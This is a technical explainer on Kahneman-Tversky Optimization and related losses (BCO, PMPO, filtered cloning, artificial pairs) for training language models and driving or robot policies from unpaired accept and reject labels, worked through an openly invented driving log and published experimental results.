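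In the next update, each accepted "creep" pushes the probability of that decision up with a force of 0.246, and each rejected "go" pushes its probability down with a force of 0.219. Both forces were 0.25 at the start of training. The force for "go" has fallen more because the policy has already halved the probability of "go".

The four accepts on "go" push the other way with the same force as the rejects, because all labels on one decision in one state sit at the same point on the curve. So we can simply count them. If reviewers accepted a decision $A$ times and rejected it $R$ times, the combined push is upwards whenever $\lambda_D A>\lambda_U R$, that is, when its acceptance rate is above

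$$\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

With equal weights the threshold is 50%. Waiting and creeping in scene A are above it and going is below.

In scene B, with the roadworks, all three decisions are below the threshold, so the labels push them all down. If the policy has only these three options, their probabilities must still add to one, so the first step moves probability to "stop", mostly from "swerve", because "swerve" has the largest surplus of rejects. A real planner has other paths, including some that nobody drove, and part of the probability would go to those.

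### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly means averaging over the new policy's decisions. That was easy with three options, but a language model would have to generate many texts at every training step, which is slow. KTO uses a shortcut instead. It takes a small group of $m$ examples that the computer processes together, called a microbatch, and shifts the decisions by one place, so that state 1 goes with decision 2, state 2 with decision 3, and the last state with decision 1. The estimate is

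$$\hat z_0=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(a_{j}|s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_{j}|s_i)}\right),\qquad j=(i \bmod m)+1.$$

All examples in the microbatch share this one number, even when they come from very different states. The mismatch is deliberate because people often chose the logged answers as clear examples of good or bad, so the answers' own implied rewards would be unusually large.

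The estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, and Scene A shows one reason. Suppose every example in the microbatch comes from that scene, so that a shifted decision still makes sense. The decisions then follow the logged frequencies, 50/30/20, rather than the new policy's 50/40/10. Their average implied reward is −0.052, while the true reference point is +0.046. Because a KL divergence can't be negative, the formula replaces negative averages with zero, which adds a separate upward bias. A microbatch of "wait", "creep", "go" and "creep" averages −0.029, so the estimate becomes zero. One with three "creeps" and a "wait" gives 0.216, nearly five times the true value.

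Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias partly on psychological grounds. People don't see everything a policy might do either, and they give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. This may be true, but it doesn't show that people's errors resemble the estimate's. The better defence is that the estimate takes little compute and training works with it.

If the reference policy was trained by cloning the same examples that serve as accepts, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so engineers can skip it and set $z_0=0$ to save computation. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend estimating $z_0$ when the cloned data is not a subset of the labelled data or when there was no cloning step.

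### Choosing the settings

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affects the result more than any other setting. The best value for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best value for DPO, because KTO's implied rewards tend to be smaller. For language models with about 8 billion parameters, the recommended starting point is $5\times10^{-6}$, compared with a DPO default of $5\times10^{-7}$. If the implied rewards of accepted and rejected examples both fall during training, the rate is too high.

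A larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten closer to the reference point. For a decision whose implied reward is 5 below that point, the slope is under 3% of its maximum at $\beta=1$ and 94% at $\beta=0.1$. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 by default, smaller values for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and values up to 0.5 when the reference policy is strong.

These numbers come from text, where an output's implied reward adds up over many words. In scene A the reference policy already waits half the time, so the implied reward of waiting cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$. At $\beta=0.1$ the curve is nearly straight over that range, so a policy with only a few options probably needs a larger $\beta$ than a language model.

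The shifted pairs require a microbatch of at least two examples. The recommended total batch size is 8 to 128 examples, and the original experiments used 32.

**Class weights.** With $n_D$ accepted and $n_U$ rejected examples, the rule is to choose weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32.$$

The invented log has 104 accepts and 96 rejects, so equal weights satisfy the rule. A driving log with 950 accepts and 50 rejects would need $\lambda_U$ between about 12.7 and 19 if $\lambda_D$ is 1.

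With equal weights on the driving log, the threshold from scene A would be 50%, so training would make every decision that people accepted more than half the time more likely, including some rather bad driving. With $\lambda_U=19$ the threshold is 95%, which equals the log's average acceptance rate. So at the lower end of the rule, the loss favours decisions that people accepted more often than the log's average.

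Ethayarajh and colleagues found the interval by trial and don't treat it as a strict rule. On a mixture of three datasets, a weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best whichever label was rarer, while on another dataset 1:1 was best. They make an exception for tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic text, and say rejects may deserve the larger total weight there. Much of driving and plant control seems to fall under this exception. In the driving example, a $\lambda_U$ of 30 would raise the threshold to about 97%, but it would also discourage more decisions that were probably fine.

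### Results on language models

In their 2024 experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on two families of language models, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). They used human preference pairs directly for DPO, and for KTO they split each pair into an accept for the preferred answer and a reject for the other. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with reference answers, many of them written by people.

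When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning for language models, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The difference was not significant on the Pythia models. DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced much longer answers, some of which continued into invented conversations.

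Splitting pairs leaves an accept and a reject for every prompt, which is more than an operating log contains. In one of two further experiments that removed this advantage, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral-7B, another language model, on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. It beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs and 65.2% for KTO on all the answers. The margins of error are nearly 4 points each way, so the comparison shows that KTO did about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it did better. When people judged the answers, on 214 prompts per method, KTO trained on all the answers won 72.9% of the time and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference.

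In the other experiment, they discarded up to 90% of the accepted answers for Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the complete data. This doesn't show that a driving planner can be trained adequately with a tenth of its rejects, because a fleet's log is usually short of rejects rather than accepts, and each reject is informative only about the kind of mistake it marks.

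Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the loss to see which mattered. They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by an AI model, and tested it on several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training loss | GSM8K | BBH |
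|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, $z_0$ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, curve replaced by $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, curve replaced by a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, accepts at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, accepts at double weight | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The shape of the curve mattered most. With $\log\sigma$, the gradient stays nearly at full strength on examples that the policy fits badly, as it does in DPO, and the scores were close to DPO's. With a straight line, the gradient doesn't weaken for any example, and performance on BBH collapsed. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by about 4 points on each benchmark.

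The paper gives one score per variant, without measuring variation between runs. In later experiments in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), KTO's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of about 2 points over five runs of a smaller model. The effect of the curve is much larger than that, but the effect of the reference point is less certain. The curve also didn't help on every test. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, the $\log\sigma$ version scored 36.6 and standard KTO scored 31.2.

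Other groups have found smaller advantages for KTO, or none. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) used one of the preference datasets from the original experiments and found that KTO improved on fine-tuning by about half as much as DPO did.

Li compared the losses using the same code and data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 49.8% with DPO, a difference well within chance. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% with KTO and 83.9% with DPO, though these are effectively single runs. Li used the same learning rate for both methods, which should hurt KTO if the advice above is right. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's default rate for both in most of their experiments, so the shared rate alone can't explain why KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K disappeared. Some of that lead may have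 come from formatting. Li found that the gap between the best and worst of five training methods shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on a harder mathematics test. Li attributed most of the GSM8K differences to whether the model wrote its answer in the expected form.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO beat the human-written news summaries 51.1% of the time. When a larger model supplied examples from the news domain, the figure rose to 83.0%. Plain supervised fine-tuning on those examples reached 83.4%, but training on them made the models' answers much less varied.

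### What the psychology contributes

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider family that they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the family if it can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[c_{s,a}\,v_{s,a}\big(r(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim Q}\,r(s,a')\big)\Big]+C.$$

Here $r$ is the implied reward, possibly rescaled, $Q$ is a distribution over actions that supplies the reference point, and $v$ is a value function that never decreases. The coefficients $c_{s,a}$ can be positive or negative but not zero, and $C$ depends only on the data. DPO fits this definition, with $v=\log\sigma$ and $Q$ putting all its probability on the dispreferred action. So does PPO-Clip, a standard reinforcement-learning loss. The current version of the paper revises the proofs, and its argument for PPO-Clip takes $Q$ to be a blend of the old and new policies, chosen so that the reference point is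 exactly zero.

The definition of a human-aware loss requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so meeting it is weak evidence that a loss resembles human judgment. Even KTO with a linear value function meets it, and that version scored 6.1% on BBH.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether belonging to the family helps by comparing two losses inside it (DPO and a version of PPO-Clip that learns from fixed data) with two outside it. The two inside the family did at least as well at every model size, though the difference was significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. But both also use a probability ratio to compare the new policy with a reference policy, and the other two losses don't. With only four losses, the experiment can't separate the benefit of using this ratio from the benefit of resembling human judgment.

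The success of KTO's curve doesn't support the psychology much either, because the curve seems to have helped by leveling off at both ends, which the human curve doesn't do. The 1992 formula for the human curve has an exponent of 0.88, so a tenfold larger gain is worth 7.6 times as much. That makes the curve nearly straight, with no upper limit. On KTO's curve with $\beta=1$, going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 10 only slightly more than doubles the distance from the midpoint, and larger gains add almost nothing. The paper reports no test of the 1992 power function. The closest variant it did test, a straight line, did worst.

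Loss aversion has even less support. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, so people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. KTO weighs the two labels equally by default, and its rule for class weights leans towards accepts. Halving the weight on accepts, which roughly matches the human ratio, cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, though it slightly raised the score on a programming test, from 30.9 to 32.2.

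These benchmarks reward right answers more than they punish bad ones, so they may understate the benefit of loss aversion. But an engineer training a car can justify giving rejects more weight by the harm a crash would do, without any theory of how people feel about losses. Popular explanations tend to be unclear about loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should push harder than a thumbs-up, but lists default weights of 1.0 for both.

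KTO's class weights aren't quite loss aversion, because they depend on the label, while in prospect theory $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point. The two agree only if training ends with every accepted decision above $z_0$ and every rejected one below. In scene A, the accepted "wait" decisions are below $z_0$ but still get the weight for accepts.

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that KTO can also be explained without psychology, as a classifier that separates accepted from rejected examples. If both classes have equal total weight, the lowest possible loss is one minus the total variation distance between their distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. In scene A, the accepts are 62% "wait", 33% "creep" and 5% "go", and the rejects are 19%, 22% and 59%. The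 distance is 0.54, so the loss could fall from 1 at the start of training to 0.46 at best.

Reaching that minimum requires extreme implied rewards, which are impossible in scene A because the reward of waiting can't exceed 0.69. The limit is much higher when the reference policy spreads its probability over many texts or paths. In the classifier view, a curve that levels off would also help with noisy labels, because no single example can add more than its class weight to the loss. Other losses for the same labels start from statistics. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024), for instance, derives its loss from expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting probability models.

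Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. The function seems no more likely to describe how a safety driver decides whether to take the wheel. The evidence so far suggests that prospect theory was a useful source of ideas for the loss, but that KTO's results don't depend on the theory accurately describing the people who supply the labels.

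*Humanline*, whose authors include Liu and Ethayarajh, is the most serious attempt to use more of prospect theory. It adds the part that KTO left out, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues limit how far each word's probability ratio can stray from 1, and they derive this limit as a simplified form of that tendency. They also update the reference policy during training, reasoning that people's standards change as the policy improves.

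On an instruction-following test, models that learned from their own fresh answers had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of models that learned from a fixed dataset. Updating the reference policy and limiting the ratios closed this gap for DPO, KTO and a third loss. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, which an engineer might try without knowing about prospect theory, but both changes were needed to close the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee prospect theory applies to generated text as it does to money.

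Getting results from old data as good as those from fresh data would be very useful to anyone who can train only from a log, but how well this works depends on the data. Training on the quarter of the examples to which the reference policy assigned the lowest probability gave significantly worse models than training on the rest. In a driving log, that quarter might contain many of the human corrections.

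## Other losses for the same labels and how to choose among them

Several other losses use the same unpaired labels as KTO. They all treat accepts in much the same way, by making the logged decision more likely, and differ mainly in how they treat rejects.

### Cloning only the accepted decisions

In filtered cloning, the simplest method, engineers delete every rejected decision from the log and train a policy to imitate the rest. They need no reference policy, reference point or class weights. In scene A of the invented log, the accepted decisions are 62% waiting, 33% creeping and 5% going, and the trained policy copies that split. Each decision's share is its logged frequency times its acceptance rate, rescaled so the shares add to one.

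Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive the same rule theoretically. If the aim is to maximise the chance of an accept, one round of expectation-maximisation starting from the reference policy amounts to cloning the accepted decisions. A second round would make "go" rarer, but it would normally need labels on the new policy's own decisions, which an offline learner can't collect. So the clone still chooses "go" 5% of the time, although reviewers rejected "go" four times out of five.

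Filtering also changes the mix of situations the policy trains on. Scenes A and B supply 100 decisions each, but the roadworks in scene B supply only 31 of the 104 accepts. The new policy therefore trains less on the scene that the old policy handled badly.

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) cloned only safe runs, 100 for each of 12 simulated control tasks. Every cloned run was within the limit on cost, a measure of how unsafe a run is, yet the resulting policy exceeded the limit on six tasks, and on five of them its cost was over three times the limit. One likely reason is that small copying errors take the policy into states that the safe runs never visited. The discarded unsafe runs might have shown what to avoid there.

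### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues treat the labels as a classification problem, which is to predict whether a reviewer will accept a given decision. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), needs no separate classifier, because it uses the policy's own implied reward $r$ as the logit, the number that $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{BCO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepts}}\log\sigma(\beta r-\delta)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejects}}\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r),$$

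where $\delta$ is the reward shift, which does the job of KTO's reference point. The loss averages accepts and rejects separately, so the two labels carry equal total weight however many there are of each.

Jung and colleagues justify this loss by proving that it is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Take an accepted and a rejected decision in the same state, and write $g$ and $h$ for $\beta$ times their implied rewards. Leaving out the shift for now, multiply the two probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct labels:

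$$\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-h)=\frac{1}{(1+e^{-g})(1+e^{h})}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-h)}+e^{-g}+e^{h}}<\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-h)}}=\sigma(g-h).$$

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

$$-\log\sigma(g-h)<-\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-h).$$

The left side is the DPO loss for the pair, and the right side is the classification loss for the two labels. If training makes the right side small, the left side must be small too.

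The gap between the two sides comes from the extra terms $e^{-g}+e^{h}$. Subtracting $\delta$ from both $g$ and $h$ doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on $g-h$, but it changes the extra terms to $e^{-(g-\delta)}+e^{h-\delta}$. The product of these two terms is $e^{h-g}$ for every $\delta$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\delta=(g+h)/2$.

Suppose both decisions have become less likely during training, with $g=-1$ and $h=-3$. The DPO loss is 0.13, because the policy ranks them correctly. Without a shift, the classification loss is 1.36, most of it from the accepted decision's negative reward. With $\delta=-2$, it falls to 0.63. In practice, BCO uses a single $\delta$ for all the data, halfway between the average scaled rewards of the accepts and the rejects, and updates it as a moving average.

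The proof doesn't fully apply to an operating log. If $g$ comes from one state and $h$ from another, the algebra still holds, but it bounds a DPO loss that relies on the doubtful assumption that the two $Z$ terms are equal. The theorem explains why BCO should behave like DPO on preference pairs split into separate examples, but it gives much less reason to trust BCO on decisions from unrelated junctions.

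BCO uses the $\log\sigma$ curve, so it keeps learning from labels that strongly contradict the policy, while KTO learns little from them. If an accepted decision is 3 units below the reference point (with $\beta=1$), the weight on the gradient that raises its probability is 0.95 in BCO and 0.045 in KTO.

Jung and colleagues tested the losses on four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two preference datasets, BCO did about as well as DPO and mostly better than KTO. They then used HelpSteer2, a dataset whose answers people had scored for helpfulness, and counted a score of 4 as an accept and anything lower as a reject. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

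They blame KTO's reference point, which fell to zero early in training in the run they plotted. The average implied reward of logged answers should become negative as the policy moves away from the reference policy. KTO's estimate can't go below zero, so it keeps the policy closer to the reference. Their measurements fit this, because BCO moved the policy about as far from the reference as DPO did, while KTO and an unshifted version of BCO moved it less.

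The comparison probably put KTO at a disadvantage, though. Jung and colleagues used learning rates of $2\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ for all the losses, at most a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. On HelpSteer2, where 39% of the labels were accepts, the appendix lists the larger KTO class weight, 1.58, for the rejects. The accepts needed the larger weight to balance the classes, so unless this is a misprint, the weights made the imbalance worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's curve mostly did better than $\log\sigma$, but they kept KTO's reference point in both versions, so neither paper settles which curve is better.

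### How much the degree of approval matters

The curve also determines whether training distinguishes a decision that nearly everyone accepts from one that a bare majority accepts. Suppose reviewers accepted a decision $A$ times and rejected it $R$ times, every label has equal weight, and the decision's implied reward can take any value. With $u$ as the scaled reward minus the reference point, the logistic loss $-A\log\sigma(u)-R\log\sigma(-u)$ is lowest where $\sigma(u)=A/(A+R)$, which means

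$$u=\log\frac{A}{R}.$$

This is the log-odds of acceptance. In scene A it is $\log(45/5)=2.20$ for waiting, 1.39 for creeping and −1.39 for going. For a decision that reviewers accepted 55% of the time, it would be 0.20.

KTO's loss for the same decision is $A(1-\sigma(u))+R\,\sigma(u)$, which is linear in $\sigma(u)$, so its minimum is always at one end. If accepts outnumber rejects, KTO keeps pushing the reward up, though more weakly as the sigmoid flattens. It pushes the rewards for waiting and creeping in the same direction without limit, and would do the same for the decision with 55% approval.

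In a real policy, the implied rewards can't vary independently, because probabilities must add to one. The table shows where each method converges in scene A when $\beta=1$ and every label has equal weight, with KTO's reference point fixed at zero.

| | Reference policy | Filtered cloning | Logistic, $\delta=0$ | Logistic, $\delta=-1.75$ | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 50% | 62% | 64% | 78% | 68% |
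| creep | 30% | 33% | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| go | 20% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Expected acceptance | 73% | 83% | 84% | 87% | 87% |

Without a shift, the logistic loss requires a reward of 2.20 for waiting, but the maximum possible is 0.69. The policy ends up at a compromise near the reference policy, much as it did with the unshifted loss for Jung and colleagues. A shift of −1.75 lets all three decisions reach their log-odds exactly. KTO achieves the same expected acceptance, but it removes "go" altogether and divides the probability more evenly between the other two decisions.

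Scene B would need a shift of +0.73 because reviewers rejected most of what the system did there. A shared shift can't fit both scenes, so the difficulty of a scene still partly affects the policy.

### PMPO and learning from rejects alone

Abdolmaleki and colleagues keep a separate term for each label in their method, preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (PMPO). Training maximises

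$$J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepts}}\log\pi(a|s)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejects}}\log\pi(a|s)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term clones accepted decisions, the second makes rejected ones less likely, and the third keeps the policy near the reference policy. The setting $\alpha$ divides the weight between the two labels, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the KL term. This KL divergence has the opposite direction to the one in KTO's reference point, so it grows when the new policy stops doing something that the reference policy often did.

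With only accepts ($\alpha=1$), the KL term is optional, and PMPO without it is filtered cloning. The KL term is essential with only rejects ($\alpha=0$) because the second term alone has no maximum, as the policy can always increase it by pushing the probability of some rejected decision closer to zero. The second term also doesn't determine where that probability should go.

The KL term fixes this because, if we know what the reference policy does, rejects alone give the same answer as accepts alone. Filtered cloning makes each decision's probability proportional to its reference probability times its chance of acceptance. Since the chance of acceptance is one minus the chance of rejection, we can get the same policy by removing the rejected decisions from the reference policy's decisions and rescaling. In scene A, the reference policy's 100 decisions are 50 waits, 30 creeps and 20 goes.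 Removing the 5, 6 and 16 rejects leaves 45, 24 and 4, or 62/33/5 after rescaling.

The derivation also gives $\kappa$ as one divided by the share of decisions that reviewers rejected, which is $1/0.27\approx3.7$ in scene A. Larger values of $\kappa$ keep more of the rejected behaviour. Below about 3.0, the push against "go" outweighs the KL term no matter how rare "go" becomes, so the objective again has no maximum.

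The control experiments support this. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite on tasks such as running, standing and handling objects. In each state the reference policy proposed four actions, a learned value function scored them, and the best two counted as accepts and the other two as rejects. PMPO learned the tasks from accepts, from rejects or from both, and matched or beat MPO, the older method it extends. With rejects alone, training was very sensitive to $\kappa$, could collapse quickly without the KL term, and worked well only when $\kappa$ was above 1. With accepts alone, $\kappa$ hardly mattered, and with both labels the best results generally needed $\kappa$ above 0.5.

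This was online learning with four labelled actions per state, many more than a car's log contains. A second experiment was closer to a real log. It used 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them bad, of a robot stacking objects. Each state had only one action, which a value function labelled in the first 40,000 episodes, while the KL term used all 140,000. The KL term becomes ordinary behaviour cloning when it is estimated from recorded decisions, so unlabelled decisions are useful too.

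| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 24 |
| Accepts only | 27 |
| Accepts and cloning everything | 26 |
| Rejects and cloning everything | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Here most of the improvement came from the rejects. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural data. The labels also came from a value function trained on recorded rewards, which is probably more consistent than a group of safety drivers. Still, a fleet's log, like this dataset, has a small labelled part and a far larger unlabelled part.

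The suggested settings are $\alpha=0.5$ when both labels are equally reliable, a different $\alpha$ if engineers trust one label more, and a larger $\kappa$ as rejects get more weight. The method needs a good estimate of the KL term, which a log with too few examples of the reference policy's ordinary behaviour will not provide.

### Scoring candidates separately

BCO, KTO and PMPO need the probability that the policy gives to a logged decision, and some planners can't supply one. Engineers can instead train a second network, a scorer, that takes a state and a candidate action and predicts whether people would accept that action. Ren and colleagues use a similar scorer for driving paths. A reject label lowers the score of the rejected action, but the policy doesn't change until engineers use the scores to pick among candidates or to choose new targets for cloning.

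Scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a scorer trained with the logistic loss can match the log-odds of acceptance in both scenes at once. In scene B these are −0.41 for stopping, −0.85 for edging past and −2.20 for swerving. Stopping still scores highest, so it is the best of the three, but its negative score means that people reject even that option more often than not. A system could respond to a negative top score by slowing down or asking for help.

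The scorer's output can also be used in the KL-regularised formula from the first section. Multiplying each reference probability in scene A by $e^{\text{score}}$ and rescaling gives 78/21/1, the same policy that the logistic loss produces with the ideal shift.

A scorer will give a number to any candidate, including paths unlike anything in the log, so a planner that searches widely for the highest score will tend to find the scorer's mistakes. Losses built on implied reward partly protect against this because they start from a reference policy that rarely produces such paths. With a scorer, engineers have to limit the list of candidates themselves.

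### Building artificial pairs

Engineers can create the missing half of each pair and use DPO instead of changing the loss. Each way of doing this requires an assumption about a comparison that no person has made.

The crudest way to produce dispreferred actions is to add noise. In one baseline, Xia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their robot-arm policy's predicted actions and treated the results as dispreferred. This assumes that the noisy actions are worse and that they resemble the robot's real mistakes. But a random nudge to the gripper may be harmless, and it doesn't resemble reaching for the wrong block. The method also doesn't use the real rejects.

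Another baseline treated behaviour before a takeover as dispreferred and behaviour after it as preferred. This baseline uses real mistakes, but it compares behaviour from different states. It assumes that the human's later situation was no harder than the robot's earlier one, and that the takeover was justified and came soon after the fault.

On four simulated tasks, the starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. Noise pairs lowered this to 37.0%, and before-and-after pairs raised it to 41.5%. The four task results for KTO on the unpaired labels average 44.5%, though the paper reports 43.5%. With 50 trials per task, even the largest gap, between the noise pairs and KTO, could be chance. On a real robot arm, before-and-after pairs raised the success rate for fitting a square block onto a peg from 65% to 75%, over 20 trials.

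Verma and colleagues sample the missing action in each pair from the policy as it trains. They treat the logged action as preferred if it came from a safe run and the policy's action as preferred if the logged one came from an unsafe run. Both actions share a state, but the method assumes that the policy's action is always worse than one logged in a safe run and better than one logged in an unsafe run.

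That assumption often failed. In a simulated running task, about 70% of the pairs had false labels early in training and 62% later. In a walking task, the share fell from 54% to 38%. The paper defines false labels loosely, so these percentages are less informative than the comparison with another method. That method took the missing action from the most similar state in the opposite part of the log, where one was available. It gave more false labels in both tasks, starting at about 90% in running and 75% in walking.

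Training worked despite this noise because Verma and colleagues added a term that clones the safe actions. The full method stayed within the cost limit on 11 of the 12 tasks, using 100 safe runs and only 20 unsafe ones. When they removed the cloning term, the policy became overcautious and its task performance collapsed within 10,000 steps.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) comes closer to a real preference pair. While a person has control, the policy keeps making predictions on a fixed schedule, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The method pairs each of these shadow predictions, as the dispreferred option, with the actions the robot executed next, as the preferred one. It drops a prediction if the person accepts it when handing back control. Each pair has two options for the same moment, one of them from a human. The method assumes that every other shadow prediction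 was worse than what the robot did, but the person may just not have handed back control yet. Short takeovers may contain no scheduled prediction and so produce no pair. The method can produce pairs from an old log only if the software recorded predictions during takeovers or engineers can rerun the policy on the saved sensor data.

### Choosing by the data

Noise is the hardest property to plan for, because the best loss depends on how many labels there are for each kind of situation. Suppose one in ten labels is wrong at random. The recorded acceptance rate in scene A falls from 90% to 82% for waiting and rises from 20% to 26% for going. With plenty of labels, the logistic loss still ranks waiting above going, with log-odds of 1.52 and −1.05. But if a rare scene has a single label and it is wrong, a large network can fit it perfectly, and BCO will keep training the network toward that fit.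 Under KTO, such a label stops affecting the network sooner. If the same happens to correct labels on hard cases, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

The recommendations below are based more on how the losses work than on experiments, because most published comparisons use language models or a few simulated tasks.

| What the log contains | What to try first | What to check |
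|---|---|---|
| Only accepts | Filtered cloning | Whether hard situations still appear often enough after filtering |
| Mostly rejects | PMPO, with unlabelled decisions for the KL term; KTO with a raised $\lambda_D$ if there are some accepts | That the KL weight is high enough to prevent collapse |
| Noisy labels, few for each kind of situation | KTO | Whether the policy is ignoring correct labels on hard cases |
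| Noisy labels, many for each kind of situation | BCO, or a scorer with the logistic loss | Whether one reward shift suits both easy and hard scenes |
| No usable action probabilities | A separate scorer | That the candidates resemble decisions in the log |
| Policy predictions recorded during takeovers | DPO on same-state pairs | Whether people kept control after the policy's predictions had become acceptable |

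## Adapting the losses to sequences and continuous actions

In the examples so far, every decision had its own label and the policy chose from a short list of options. Most physical systems don't work like that. One label may cover three seconds of driving, in which the planner made thirty decisions. A steering angle can take any value, so the log rarely contains the same action twice, and we can't count accepts and rejects per action. Some planners also can't supply the action probability that KTO, BCO and PMPO need.

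### Scoring a whole segment

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends KTO to segments with a method called PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment). People mark each segment as safe or unsafe, so the accept and reject labels cover only safety.

The probability of a segment $\tau$ is a product. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the world's probability for each state that follows. The world behaves the same way under both policies, so its part cancels when we divide the segment's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy. Taking the logarithm turns what remains into a sum, which serves as the segment's score:

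$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can give later steps less weight, though PreSa's experiments set it to 1. Hejna and colleagues had already used such sums to compare pairs of segments. Under their regret model, the log-ratio for the best policy is proportional to the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than that policy's average result from the same state. DPO is the special case in which both segments last one step and start from the same state.

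PreSa then subtracts a reference point $z_0$, which is the average score of the logged segments. KTO's estimate can't fall below zero, but this average can, much like the reward shift in BCO. As in KTO, no gradient passes through it. The logistic curve and the class weights complete the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{safety}}=\lambda_D\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepts}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(R(\tau)-z_0))\big]+\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejects}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-R(\tau)))\big].$$

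### Dividing the blame within a segment

With $\gamma=1$, this loss pushes the log-probability of every action in a segment equally hard. If a planner drives well for 25 steps and badly for the last five, a reject lowers the probability of all 30 actions. As with a blame window that is too long, accepts elsewhere in the log can correct this, except in rare situations.

Summing log-ratios over a segment also makes the loss curve flatten sooner. Suppose $z_0=0$ and $\beta=1$, and training has made each action in an accepted segment 10% more likely than under the reference policy. For a one-step segment, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is still 99.8% of its maximum. For a 64-step segment, the score is 6.1 and the gradient has dropped below 1% of its maximum. So $\beta$ probably needs to shrink as segments get longer.

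A rejected segment can also reach the flat part of the curve because of a change to a harmless action. If training makes one such action 400 times less likely, the score falls by 6 and the loss provides little gradient for the whole segment, even though the action that caused the reject may be almost as likely as before.

Spreading one label over many steps assumes that the label is likely to apply to each step. For pairs, *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robot policies from corrupted feedback, explicitly assumes that if a person prefers one trajectory to another, each step in the preferred one is likely to be better than the matching step in the other. This seems reasonable when one robot is clumsy throughout, but it is a poor assumption when an attempt goes well until the robot drops the part in the last second.

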